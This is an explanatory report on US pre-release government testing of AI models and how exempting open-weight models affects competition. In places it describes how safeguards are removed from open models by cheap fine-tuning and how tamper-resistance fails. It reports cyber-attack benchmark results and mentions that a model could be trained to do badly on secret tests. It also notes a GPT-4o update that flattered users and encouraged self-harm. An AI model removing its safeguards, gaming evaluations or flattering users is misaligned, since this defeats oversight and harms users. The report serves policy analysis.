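# Government safety testing of AI models before release: effects on competition between closed labs and open-model developers

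## What is pre-release review, and how do open and closed models differ under it?

Pre-release review is testing of an AI model by or for a government before the developer makes the model generally available. Testers look mainly for abilities that matter to national security, such as breaking into computer networks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, does this work in the United States, and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does it in Britain. Developers in both countries take part voluntarily. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were then unreleased, by May 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

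Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 (the June order) made the practice more formal. It asks companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House then completed the detailed rules (the August framework) but did not publish them. The plan exempts "open" models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Whether that exemption helps or hurts open developers depends on what they sell and on what a review involves.

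### How open and closed developers earn money

Much of what a language model has learned is stored in its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts until the model can produce humanlike text. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* describes the two ways of handling them. Closed-model developers keep the weights on private servers and let customers use the model through an app or a programming interface. Open-weight developers publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model privately or customise it.

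People often call such models "open source", but the term usually overstates how open they are. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers withhold the training data or the full code. Outsiders can therefore alter the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. For review, the weights are what matter, because users need nothing else to run and change the model.

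Closed developers earn their money by charging for access to their models, either by the token (a fragment of a word) or by monthly subscription. This works because customers can get the model only from the developer or one of its partners.

Open developers often charge for use of their models too. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM series of open models, charges $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens for GLM-5.3, and sells coding subscriptions at $18 to $168 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an August 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch. But once the weights are public, other hosting companies can sell access to the same model if the licence allows it, which limits the price the developer can charge.

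Publishing weights therefore makes most sense for a company that gains from wide use in some other way. Özcan and colleagues mention two commercial motives: encouraging other firms to build on the model, and raising demand for the developer's other products. A chip maker can sell more hardware, since every organisation that runs its own copy of a model needs processors. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, backs Reflection, an American open developer. Customisation and support also bring in customers. Reflection supplies models to the US national laboratories, and its chief executive, Misha Laskin, explained in Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) that scientists need full access to a model to understand and customise it.

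Reflection, an open-model developer, agreed to pay $150 million a month for computing power from July 2026 through 2029, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). That comes to more than $6 billion. An open developer spending that much has investors and deadlines much as a closed one does, and a three-month delay would hurt it too.

### The steps of a review

A review begins when the developer gives testers access to the unreleased model, often with more access than the public will get. CAISI says developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, and its agreements allow for testing in classified environments. For work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave UK AISI "helpful-only" variants of its models, with certain guardrails removed, along with non-public prototypes of its safeguard systems and internal guidance on its policies. OpenAI had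 to do custom work to provide all this.

The testers then measure what the model can do. For example, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test of Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, on 41 tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark. In each task, the model has to develop a working attack from a real vulnerability in V8, the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open model. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The most capable models in the comparison achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

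The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The most cyber-capable US models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no active defenders and was deliberately built with a path for the attacker. Success there therefore shows that a model can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it a way in, but not that it could break into a well-run bank.

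Capability tests measure what a model can do when unrestricted, while safeguard tests measure how well its safeguards stop users from getting harmful help. Safeguards include refusal training, input and output filters, and account monitoring. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. The institutes had switched off the system-level safeguards on the US closed models, so the comparison's scores rank the models by ability and do not show what a member of the public could get from each product.

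The difference between the two kinds of test matters a great deal for closed models, because the case for releasing one with dangerous capabilities depends heavily on its safeguards. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the model had reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning that with the right tools it can find unknown flaws and attack many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it anyway, and separately reported that it was much harder to jailbreak (trick into doing what it would normally refuse to do) than its predecessor.

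After the tests, the developer receives feedback and decides what to change. CAISI describes the results as "voluntary product improvements". Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that both institutes tested several successive versions of one of the company's safeguards and that their findings helped strengthen its defences. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* says this work is meant to inform governments about AI's risks and to help leading developers secure their systems. A company under review thus gets expert security help that its competitors must find elsewhere.

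The developer then releases the model. Under the CAISI agreements, testing can continue after that.

### Why release mode matters

A closed developer can still change or withdraw a model if problems appear after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI published and users were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing gpt-oss-120b, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have.

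Safeguards are also easier to remove from open models. Anyone who runs a model on their own machine can easily disable a filter that sits outside it. Refusals trained into the weights are a little harder to remove, but a user can do it by fine-tuning, or training the model further on a small set of new examples. In 2024, *Public Safety*, part of a report by the US telecommunications agency NTIA, cited researchers who had removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. Developers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove, but Casper and colleagues found that the best tamper-resistant methods failed under independent attack after several hundred steps of fine-tuning. They add that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

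Keeping hazardous material out of the training data is a more durable safeguard, because users cannot reactivate knowledge the model never acquired. It is unclear whether this would work for hacking, the main focus of the June order, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

Testing the original model therefore provides less information about an open model than about a closed one. The safeguard results lose most of their value on the day the weights are released. The capability results hold up better, particularly if the testers removed the safeguards first, but they are only a lower bound on what the model can be modified to do. For example, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2, and in the company's own tests the ExploitBench score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. The weights of GLM-5.2 were already public under a permissive licence. Few outsiders could match Z.ai's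 resources, but a reviewer who had passed GLM-5.2 on its original score would have missed how much capability a skilled team could add.

For this reason, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which Z.ai helped to write, advises developers to assess a range of possible later variants rather than one finished system. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also calls for worst-case assessments of open models under malicious fine-tuning. But Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release. The tests are expensive because an attacker can vary the data, method and length of training, and nobody can afford to try every combination. A review would probably take longer and cost more if it had to give the government as much information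 about an open model as about a closed one.

The fine-tuning attack also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through the service that let customers customise it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues from this that restricting open weights leaves the underlying weakness in place. That is a fair objection to closed developers that sell fine-tuning, but they can screen the data customers submit and close their accounts, while the publisher of open weights can do neither. Size gives frontier open models some protection, because few people can afford the hardware to retrain a model as large as GLM-5.3, which has 753 billion parameters. Tse and colleagues accept this but point out that one well-equipped team can strip the safeguards and repost the result for everyone else.

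Openness also helps with testing, because independent researchers can examine published weights directly and check the developer's claims. NTIA counted this among the public-safety benefits of open models. But if researchers find a flaw, a fix reaches only the users who choose to install it.

### Testing an open model in advance

A government can review an open model before release. Until the developer publishes the weights, the model sits on private servers, as a closed one does, and the developer can give testers the same access. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment on 23 July, and TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot has since released the weights. The public could already use the model when the assessment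 came out, but the weights, whose release cannot be reversed, were not yet public.

Z.ai went further with GLM-5.3, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It announced in August that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls, and it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Z.ai chose these partners itself and they were not a government, but a government could use the same delay for its own review. Z.ai also acknowledged that it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once the weights were released.

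An open developer can have two release dates, one for the hosted service and one for the weights. Between those dates, it can earn money from the service and still withdraw the model if the tests go badly. Proposals for tiered release, which would make a model's openness depend on its test results, rely on this interval. A developer without a hosting business doesn't have this interval, and Özcan and colleagues warn that controlled access needs continuing investment, monitoring and infrastructure.

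### Five ways in which review can change competition

Review can affect the market through five channels. Some burden the companies under review and others help them, so the direction of the overall effect is not obvious in advance.

- Delay: a developer that waits for test results loses sales in the meantime, while a rival outside the review can launch at once. The loss is greatest when a model's lead over its competitors lasts only a few months.
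- Fixed cost: preparing special versions of a model and working with the testers takes staff time that does not shrink in proportion to a company's size. The same review therefore weighs more heavily on a small developer than on a large one.
- Endorsement: customers may treat the fact of a government review as a sign of quality, whether or not the model is any safer for it. A developer that no government has tested cannot offer them that reassurance.
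- Privileged information and access: companies under review learn how the government tests and may see rules that others cannot. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that big companies had read the August framework while its authors had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.
- Uncertainty about the rules: a developer that cannot tell whether a review will apply to its next model cannot safely promise a launch date to customers or investors. In October 2026 Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still counted the range of models that the August framework covers among the things outsiders did not know.

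## Which models does the US government review, and why were open models left out?

The US government now has two processes for testing AI models before release. In the first, CAISI tests models under agreements with individual companies, the oldest of which date from 2024. The June order added the second, which is run mainly by security agencies and covers models that are unusually good at hacking. The exemption for open models is part of this newer process. It appeared only in August, and the order itself does not distinguish between open and closed models.

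### The agreements with CAISI

OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to reach agreements with the AI Safety Institute, in 2024. The institute grew out of a 2023 executive order by President Biden, and the Trump administration later renamed it CAISI. Both partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. Staff from other agencies may take part in the tests, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security specialists, gives regular feedback.

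The announcement does not limit testing to closed models. However, none of the five companies mainly develops open models, though OpenAI publishes the weights of some of its models. Nvidia and Reflection, two of the main American backers of open models, are not among the five. The leading closed labs were therefore working with government testers before anyone wrote an exemption for open models.

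CAISI's position became less certain in June. Administration officials told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while they put the new order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. Gizmodo also described a White House fight over who should review the most powerful models. The pause was either partial or short, because CAISI and its British counterpart published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July.

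### From the May draft to the June order

President Trump was due to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, raised concerns. The lobbying firm BGR compared that draft with the version Trump signed on 2 June. The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted to cut the draft's limit to 14 days.

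BGR found only one other notable change, which added the commerce secretary to the consultation process. Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and former counsel to Vice President Vance, concluded that Trump had signed practically the same document. Cooksey thought the industry still feared that a voluntary system would later become mandatory.

### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 of the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days, until 1 August, to design the review process. The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, has only a consulting role. On paper, CAISI does not lead the new process, although it has the most experience of testing commercial models.

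The three agencies had to develop a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities and use it to set a capability threshold, the measured level of ability above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. The agencies may share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but developers have no right to see the test.

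There is a reasonable case for keeping the tasks and the threshold secret. A developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do well or badly on them, and foreign governments could learn from a published threshold which abilities worry the US government. But secrecy also means that a company cannot work out for itself whether its next model will qualify and has to ask.

The threshold concerns only cyber ability, so a model that gave dangerous help with biology but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Under the order, an open model that passed the benchmark would qualify just as a closed one would.

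Under the voluntary framework that the order called for, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose trusted partners that will get it early. Early access is meant to help defenders find and fix weaknesses in their systems before the model is widely available, which would make it less useful to attackers. The order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that might use covered models, where appropriate, to protect their systems.

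The order provides for government access up to 30 days before the developer plans to release a model to "other trusted partners". General release comes later, and the order doesn't set the length of the stage in between. If the government used its full 30 days and the partners then had the model for three weeks before general release, the public would get it 51 days after the government did. Many reports misstate this timing. CBS News described the order as asking for previews before models "are released to the public", and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* refers to access "up to 30 days before release".

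Review may delay a launch by less than that figure, because a developer might have run a trial with selected customers anyway, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, and the government can finish early. But the order does not limit the wait before a public launch to 30 days.

Nothing in Section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or releasing models, so an agency cannot cite the section as its authority for making review compulsory. But the section does not remove the government's powers under other laws. The government used one of those powers the same month, when it imposed an export control order on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, as Tech Brew noted. The order containing Section 3 also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court, so a developer cannot use it to challenge the NSA director's decision.

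This helps explain why companies may not feel free to decline. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that industry executives thought bypassing the review would be risky, particularly if safety concerns came up afterwards. The scheme is legally voluntary, but probably less so in practice for a company whose next model might attract an export control order.

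### What is known about the August framework

On Monday 3 August a White House official announced that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), but the White House would not disclose the framework's contents. The next day officials went through it with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. Almost everything the public knows about it comes from unnamed people who attended those meetings or heard about them. Their accounts agree on the main points, but outsiders cannot check the framework's wording.

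The framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Neither "state of the art" nor "national security risk" is clearly defined. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports the same, citing a person familiar with the briefing. The order's definition depended on a threshold. The framework appears to have added a requirement that the model be closed-source and a looser description of capability, and it is unclear how these relate to the NSA's benchmark.

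Ramkumar's sources expected the reviews to cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but thought they might not cover Meta or Elon Musk's SpaceX, even for closed models. Axios' sources also expected many companies with less advanced systems to be left out. In practice, this separates about three leading closed labs from everyone else. A small closed lab is in much the same position as an open developer, because nobody expects it to submit its models and it cannot cite a review to customers.

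Companies that take part face demanding conditions. Axios reported that during the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them and limits on employees' access. Nolan took this to mean that a company's own staff might have to restrict their use of the model during the review. AI developers use unreleased models in their own work, so they could lose research time as well as sales. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible, which avoids testing versions that will soon change but leaves developers less time to act on the results. Officials from various parts of the administration will carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.

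The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after their release. That clause reassures companies that host or build on published weights. The government gives up little by including it, because the government could not recall published weights anyway, and the clause does not address what might happen before publication.

It is also unclear what "exempt" means in a voluntary scheme, since an exemption normally lifts a legal duty and here there is none. It could mean only that officials do not expect open developers to come forward, though they could still ask for a review. Or it could mean that officials would turn them away. Nolan found that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit their models. The order allows any "AI developers" to ask whether a model is covered, but under the framework's reported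 definition the answer for an open model would always be no. The competitive effect depends heavily on which meaning is right. A developer that can choose whether to seek a review is better off than one that must, while a developer that officials would refuse avoids the burden of review but also loses any commercial benefit.

### Plans to add open models

The exemption looked temporary almost from the start. On 5 August, Mitchell (2026) reported in the Daily Signal's *SCOOP* that officials had told companies at the previous day's meeting that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. The same day, Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, stated that initially exempt open models might later face review if they made a breakthrough in capabilities.

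The plan seemed firmer a week later, when WIRED reported on 12 August that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) described this as a reversal, or at least a softening, of what officials had told companies at the start of the month. Neither report gave a date for the change or a test score that would trigger it.

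When open models come under review depends largely on what "frontier-level" means. It could mean a fixed level of ability, as the word "threshold" in the June order suggests. Open models would then be reviewed once they reached that level, even if closed models had moved further ahead. They might reach it soon, judging by how much Z.ai improved GLM-5.3's hacking ability through fine-tuning alone. GLM-5.3 is Chinese, however, and a voluntary American scheme may never cover it.

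"Frontier-level" could also mean close to the best model available. An open model that always stayed some months behind the leading closed ones would then never qualify, however dangerous it became. This would suit open developers commercially, but it would make little sense as a security rule. The harm an attacker can do with a model depends on how well defended the targets are, and the release of a better closed model does not by itself make them safer.

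A fixed threshold works only if someone discovers that an open model has crossed it before the developer publishes the weights. The government would need developers to come forward before then, but a developer that did not know the classified threshold would have to guess when to do so.

### Why the framework left open models out

The government has not officially explained why it excluded open models. The White House had not commented on the exclusion when Tech Brew covered it in early August, and later reports of a planned extension did not include an explanation either. The possible reasons are inferences from policy documents, the design of the process and the timing of events.

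The best supported explanation is that the administration wants more American open models and did not want to burden the companies that make them. This is at least consistent with official policy. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI, and the June order's opening paragraph rejects "overly burdensome regulation". Ramkumar, a reporter, similarly described the exemption as part of an effort to make AI safe without slowing innovation, but neither official document mentions the exemption.

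Another possibility is that officials thought American open models were not yet capable enough to need review. The reported plan to add them once they reach the frontier fits this well. But low capability cannot be the full explanation, because a capability threshold already leaves out weak models, so an explicit exemption changes the outcome only for open models that would otherwise qualify. Officials may have added the exemption to reassure open developers, who could not otherwise tell whether a secret threshold applied to them.

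The process also seems to have been designed for closed models. It relies on secure storage, access logs and a period in which only chosen partners can use the model. An open developer could meet these conditions before publishing the weights. The defensive argument for early access is, if anything, stronger for open models, since hospitals and banks would be preparing for an irreversible release. But the government could not rely on the developer to keep the safeguards in place after release, so officials may have concluded that reviewing open models would achieve less. No official has made this argument publicly.

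Lobbying may also have played a part. Mitchell reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in the week before the August meeting. The Treasury was one of the three bodies responsible for the framework. The timing does not show that Huang asked for the exemption or that the meetings changed anything.

Despite these reasons, the framework still has the oddity that Nolan pointed out. It leaves out the open models that most worry US officials, which come from Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

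### The position in December 2026

As of early December, there was no known report that the White House had revised the framework to include open models or had reviewed an American open model under it. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July came before the framework and was separate from it.

The text of the framework also remains secret, although Stan reported in September that a coalition of groups from left and right had asked for it to be published. Mitchell heard the secrecy defended on the grounds of national security and because the document was still changing. In the same article, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, accepted that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but saw none for hiding how the programme works. This distinction is sensible, because a company could know how long the review takes, what the conditions are and how to ask to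 join without seeing any test questions.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four parts of the government for it on 1 September. Allen (2026) described the request and lawsuit on the group's behalf in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, and argued that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release their products. That goes further than the order, which gives officials no power to block a release, but Allen's claim may describe how the pressure feels to the companies.

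The lawsuit has produced little of the framework. The government handed over 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to a few categories of record, including the framework's text and documents that identify trusted partners. On 30 October, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found in those categories, despite a September agreement with the group, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

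The refusal came with an index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes. The framework is dated 31 July and is only seven pages long, which makes it easier to believe that its main terms have no detailed definitions. In another 28 records, nearly all of them emails, the government told AI labs which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. These records date from 25 June to 17 September, so the government was already clearing partners for at least one covered model five weeks before it finished the framework.

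According to the index, the government withheld the partners' names because they come from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. So at least some trusted partners are probably existing customers of the labs under review. This matters for competition because those labs can give important customers a new model during the weeks before its public release. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for secrecy by 6 November, and there is no known report of one since.

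On 4 October Trump also announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). Its task is to carry out an Accord on Super Intelligence with six frontier developers, and Clayton may let industry leaders set up their own body for safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). The force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

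Congress may replace the voluntary arrangement. Hashim and colleagues describe three proposals, the FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would require approval before an advanced model's release, which Hashim and colleagues think would effectively formalise what the administration already does. The SAFE AI bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Apart from emergency powers to halt a model, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

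## Does being reviewed give closed labs a government-endorsed advantage?

The August framework exempts open developers, apparently to spare them its burdens, but some fear the exemption will lose them customers. Nolan reports that smaller and open-source labs worry that the market will settle on closed models that look "government-approved".

Government review could give closed labs an advantage over open-model developers in several ways. Private buyers might read a review as government approval, and government agencies might prefer to buy from companies that have been reviewed. Reviewed labs also help choose the trusted partners that get a model early, and the largest labs saw the rules before anyone else and suggested changes to them. The evidence for these claims varies a good deal.

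### What a pass could be worth

Suppose that 80% of AI models are sound, meaning safe enough for a buyer's purpose, and that buyers cannot tell which ones. Suppose also that a government test passes 95% of the sound models and 20% of the unsound ones. Out of 100 models, 76 of the 80 sound ones pass, and so do 4 of the 20 unsound ones. Of the 80 models that pass, 76 (95%) are sound. A pass should therefore raise a buyer's confidence that a model is sound from 80% to 95%.

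Suppose the buyer is also considering an open model that the rules do not allow to take the test. The buyer's confidence in it stays at 80%, because they have learned nothing new about it. Before the test existed, this model was level with its closed rivals. Now it is 15 points behind those that passed, although the model itself has not changed.

The gap is much wider if the buyer mistakes "not reviewed" for "failed". Twenty of the 100 tested models fail, and only four of those are sound, so this buyer gives the open model a 20% chance of being sound.

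The open developer's disadvantage depends on how much damage an unsound model would do. If the damage would be $1 million, the buyer's expected loss is $50,000 with the closed model that passed and $200,000 with the open one. The open model must be $150,000 cheaper, or that much more useful, to win the sale. For the buyer who thinks the open model failed, the difference is $750,000. But if an unsound model would do only $10,000 of damage, a 15-point gap is worth $1,500, and the lower price of many open models could easily outweigh it.

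The 15-point gap reflects real information, because models that pass this test are more often sound. An open developer can close it only by offering evidence about as good. The other 60 points come from a misunderstanding, which the government could clear up by explaining who may take the test.

### Why silence usually counts against a seller

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued in 1981 that voluntary disclosure exposes weak sellers without a law requiring it. For example, four sellers might have products worth $100, $80, $60 and $40, and each can prove their product's value at no cost. If they all keep quiet, buyers will pay the average, $70. The sellers of the $100 and $80 products can get a higher price by disclosing, so they do. The other two products are worth only $50 on average, so the seller of the $60 product discloses as well. Buyers can then infer that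 the remaining product is worth $40, even if its seller keeps quiet.

Buyers can reasonably treat a seller's silence as a bad sign when every seller is able to disclose, buyers know this, and they can believe what they are told. An open developer that is not allowed to take the test has an innocent reason for having no result, but buyers who are used to distrusting silent sellers may still hold that against it.

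A careful buyer could also misjudge a model if they did not know why it had no pass. Suppose 100 models took the test and 100 were ineligible, and 80% of each group are sound. Twenty of the tested models failed, including 4 sound ones, and their developers do not disclose it. Buyers then see 120 models without a pass, of which 84 (70%) are sound. A buyer who applied that figure to an ineligible model would underestimate its chance of being sound, which is 80%.

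| What the buyer knows or believes | Confidence that the model is sound |
|---|---|
| It passed the test | 95% |
| It was not eligible for the test | 80% |
| It has no pass, and the reason is unknown | 70% |
| It failed the test | 20% |

Because buyers cannot tell ineligible models from models that failed the test, the ineligible models lose 10 points and the failed models gain 50. A closed lab with a poor result would therefore benefit from confusion about which models can take the test.

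Anyone can check whether a model's weights are public, so a buyer who knew that no open model was eligible for review would go back to 80%. But neither outsiders nor open developers know the eligibility rule for certain. If open developers could ask for a review and none did, buyers would again have some reason to be suspicious. Publishing the rule, without any of the test questions, would remove this part of the problem.

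### What buyers can learn from the US review

The example so far assumes that buyers care about what the test measures and that they learn the result. Neither assumption fits the process under the June order well.

The government's benchmark measures only how good a model is at hacking. A hospital that wants a model to summarise patients' notes can't use the results to judge how often the summaries will be wrong. Being asked for a review may suggest that a model is among the most capable, which some customers will pay for, but they can already judge capability from public benchmarks and their own trials.

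The White House order also does not provide for a certificate, pass mark or label that a company could show to customers. Buyers can learn something about a model's soundness from its release after review only if the government sometimes holds back unsound models. If every reviewed model launches, sound or not, buyers' confidence stays at 80%.

There is some reason to think that government review gives closed labs an advantage. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that June's export controls effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until the company had worked with officials on the models' security. A customer might reasonably conclude that officials had no urgent objection to a model they had seen and allowed to launch. That is much weaker than saying the model is safe, and it concerns national security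 more than the customer's own risks.

Review can also help a lab by improving its models. If testers' feedback led developers to repair half of the 20 unsound models in the example, 90 out of 100 would be sound, and a buyer who knew this could be 90% confident in a model without seeing its test results. Anthropic has reported that government testers helped it strengthen its safeguards. This advantage would come from a safer product rather than from government endorsement, but an open developer without the same help would still lose sales.

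Buyers have little official information because the benchmark is classified and, as Gizmodo described, CAISI paused its public reports. It is also unclear which companies take part. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director discussed the agency's role in the testing programme in August but did not say which companies had joined. Buyers therefore depend on the labs for this information, and a lab has an incentive to disclose only the reviews that went well. This is another difference from the market Grossman and Milgrom described, where buyers could trust what sellers disclosed.

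The only recent government test with detailed public results was of an open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. The results were hardly an endorsement, because the testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. An open developer that seeks testing can also lose customers if the results are published.

Customers may still treat a government review as an endorsement. A purchasing manager who reads that a lab worked with the US government before launch may not ask what the government measured. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs*, an advice article for executives who run companies' computer systems, suggests that a vendor that opts in could gain customers' trust, but also that the extra government oversight might frustrate customers. The effect could well be negative abroad, where a foreign ministry might not find it reassuring that the NSA,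 an American spy agency, had a model before anyone else.

### Government purchasing

A government can turn approval into sales more directly than private buyers can, by making it a condition of its contracts. The Trump administration considered a similar requirement in the spring. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) described a plan that would require the Pentagon to safety-test models used by federal, state and local governments. If open models had been unable to get this test, their developers could have lost all their government customers. The June order does not include this requirement.

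The order does, however, give labs some help in finding customers for covered models. It tells CISA to help federal agencies, local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure get cybersecurity tools and services. These include covered frontier models "where appropriate", and the August framework reportedly limits covered models to closed ones. Under the two documents, CISA would therefore help the reviewed labs reach hospitals, banks and utilities, with no mention of similar help for open models.

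This is the clearest official preference for reviewed models in the published text, but it is limited. The order's wording is broad enough to include security tools built on open models, and it does not require anyone to buy particular products. The order also appeared two months before the framework restricted the definition to closed models, so the preference may be unintended.

Review seems to matter little under the rules for ordinary federal purchases. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, issued a standard clause for AI contracts that took effect on 19 October. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) summarizes the clause's main terms and mentions no preference for models that have been through pre-release review. The clause lets the government run its own automated assessments of a language model, covering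 bias, truthfulness and safety among other things, and suspend its use at any time. If agencies rely on those assessments, an earlier review by the NSA will matter less, and suppliers of open models will have a chance to show how their models perform.

A December 2025 memo from the White House budget office also directs agencies to obtain system cards from vendors, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. A system card is a developer's report on how it trained a model, what risks it found and how the model scored in tests. A closed lab could mention in its card that the government had tested the model, but the scores the memo asks for concern accuracy and bias, which the cyber benchmark does not measure. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, sees it as a weakness that the memo lets vendors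 evaluate their own models, but this allows an open developer to meet the requirement without a government test.

One agreement links government model testing to federal purchasing. In March, CAISI agreed to help GSA develop evaluation methods for USAi, a platform that federal agencies use to try out and adopt AI systems, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026). The work includes guidelines for assessing models before agencies deploy them. The announcement does not make review a condition of sale, but labs that already work with CAISI may have a modest advantage from being familiar with its methods once agencies apply them.

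An informal preference would be harder to detect. TechTarget warns that companies with government contracts may be unofficially required to take part in the review. If that happened, a closed lab could comply, but an open developer that officials had turned away could not. But at least one company, Reflection, won work for the national laboratories without an announced CAISI agreement. It did so by offering full access to a model, which no review of a closed model provides.

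Open developers face a separate obstacle in federal purchasing, unrelated to review. GSA's June draft AI clause would have made contractors pass many of their obligations on to the companies whose models they used. Nvidia objected that the publisher of an open model might have no relationship with the government and might never see its data. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the clause would exclude these publishers from government contracts because they could not meet the obligations.

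The final clause partly answers this objection, because most obligations now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. Contractors do not have to pass the requirements on foreign control down to "fully open" models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and data. But this exception does not cover models with only their weights published, which make up most of the models that people call open. If federal contractors use open-weight models less over the next year, this clause may be as much a cause as the review.

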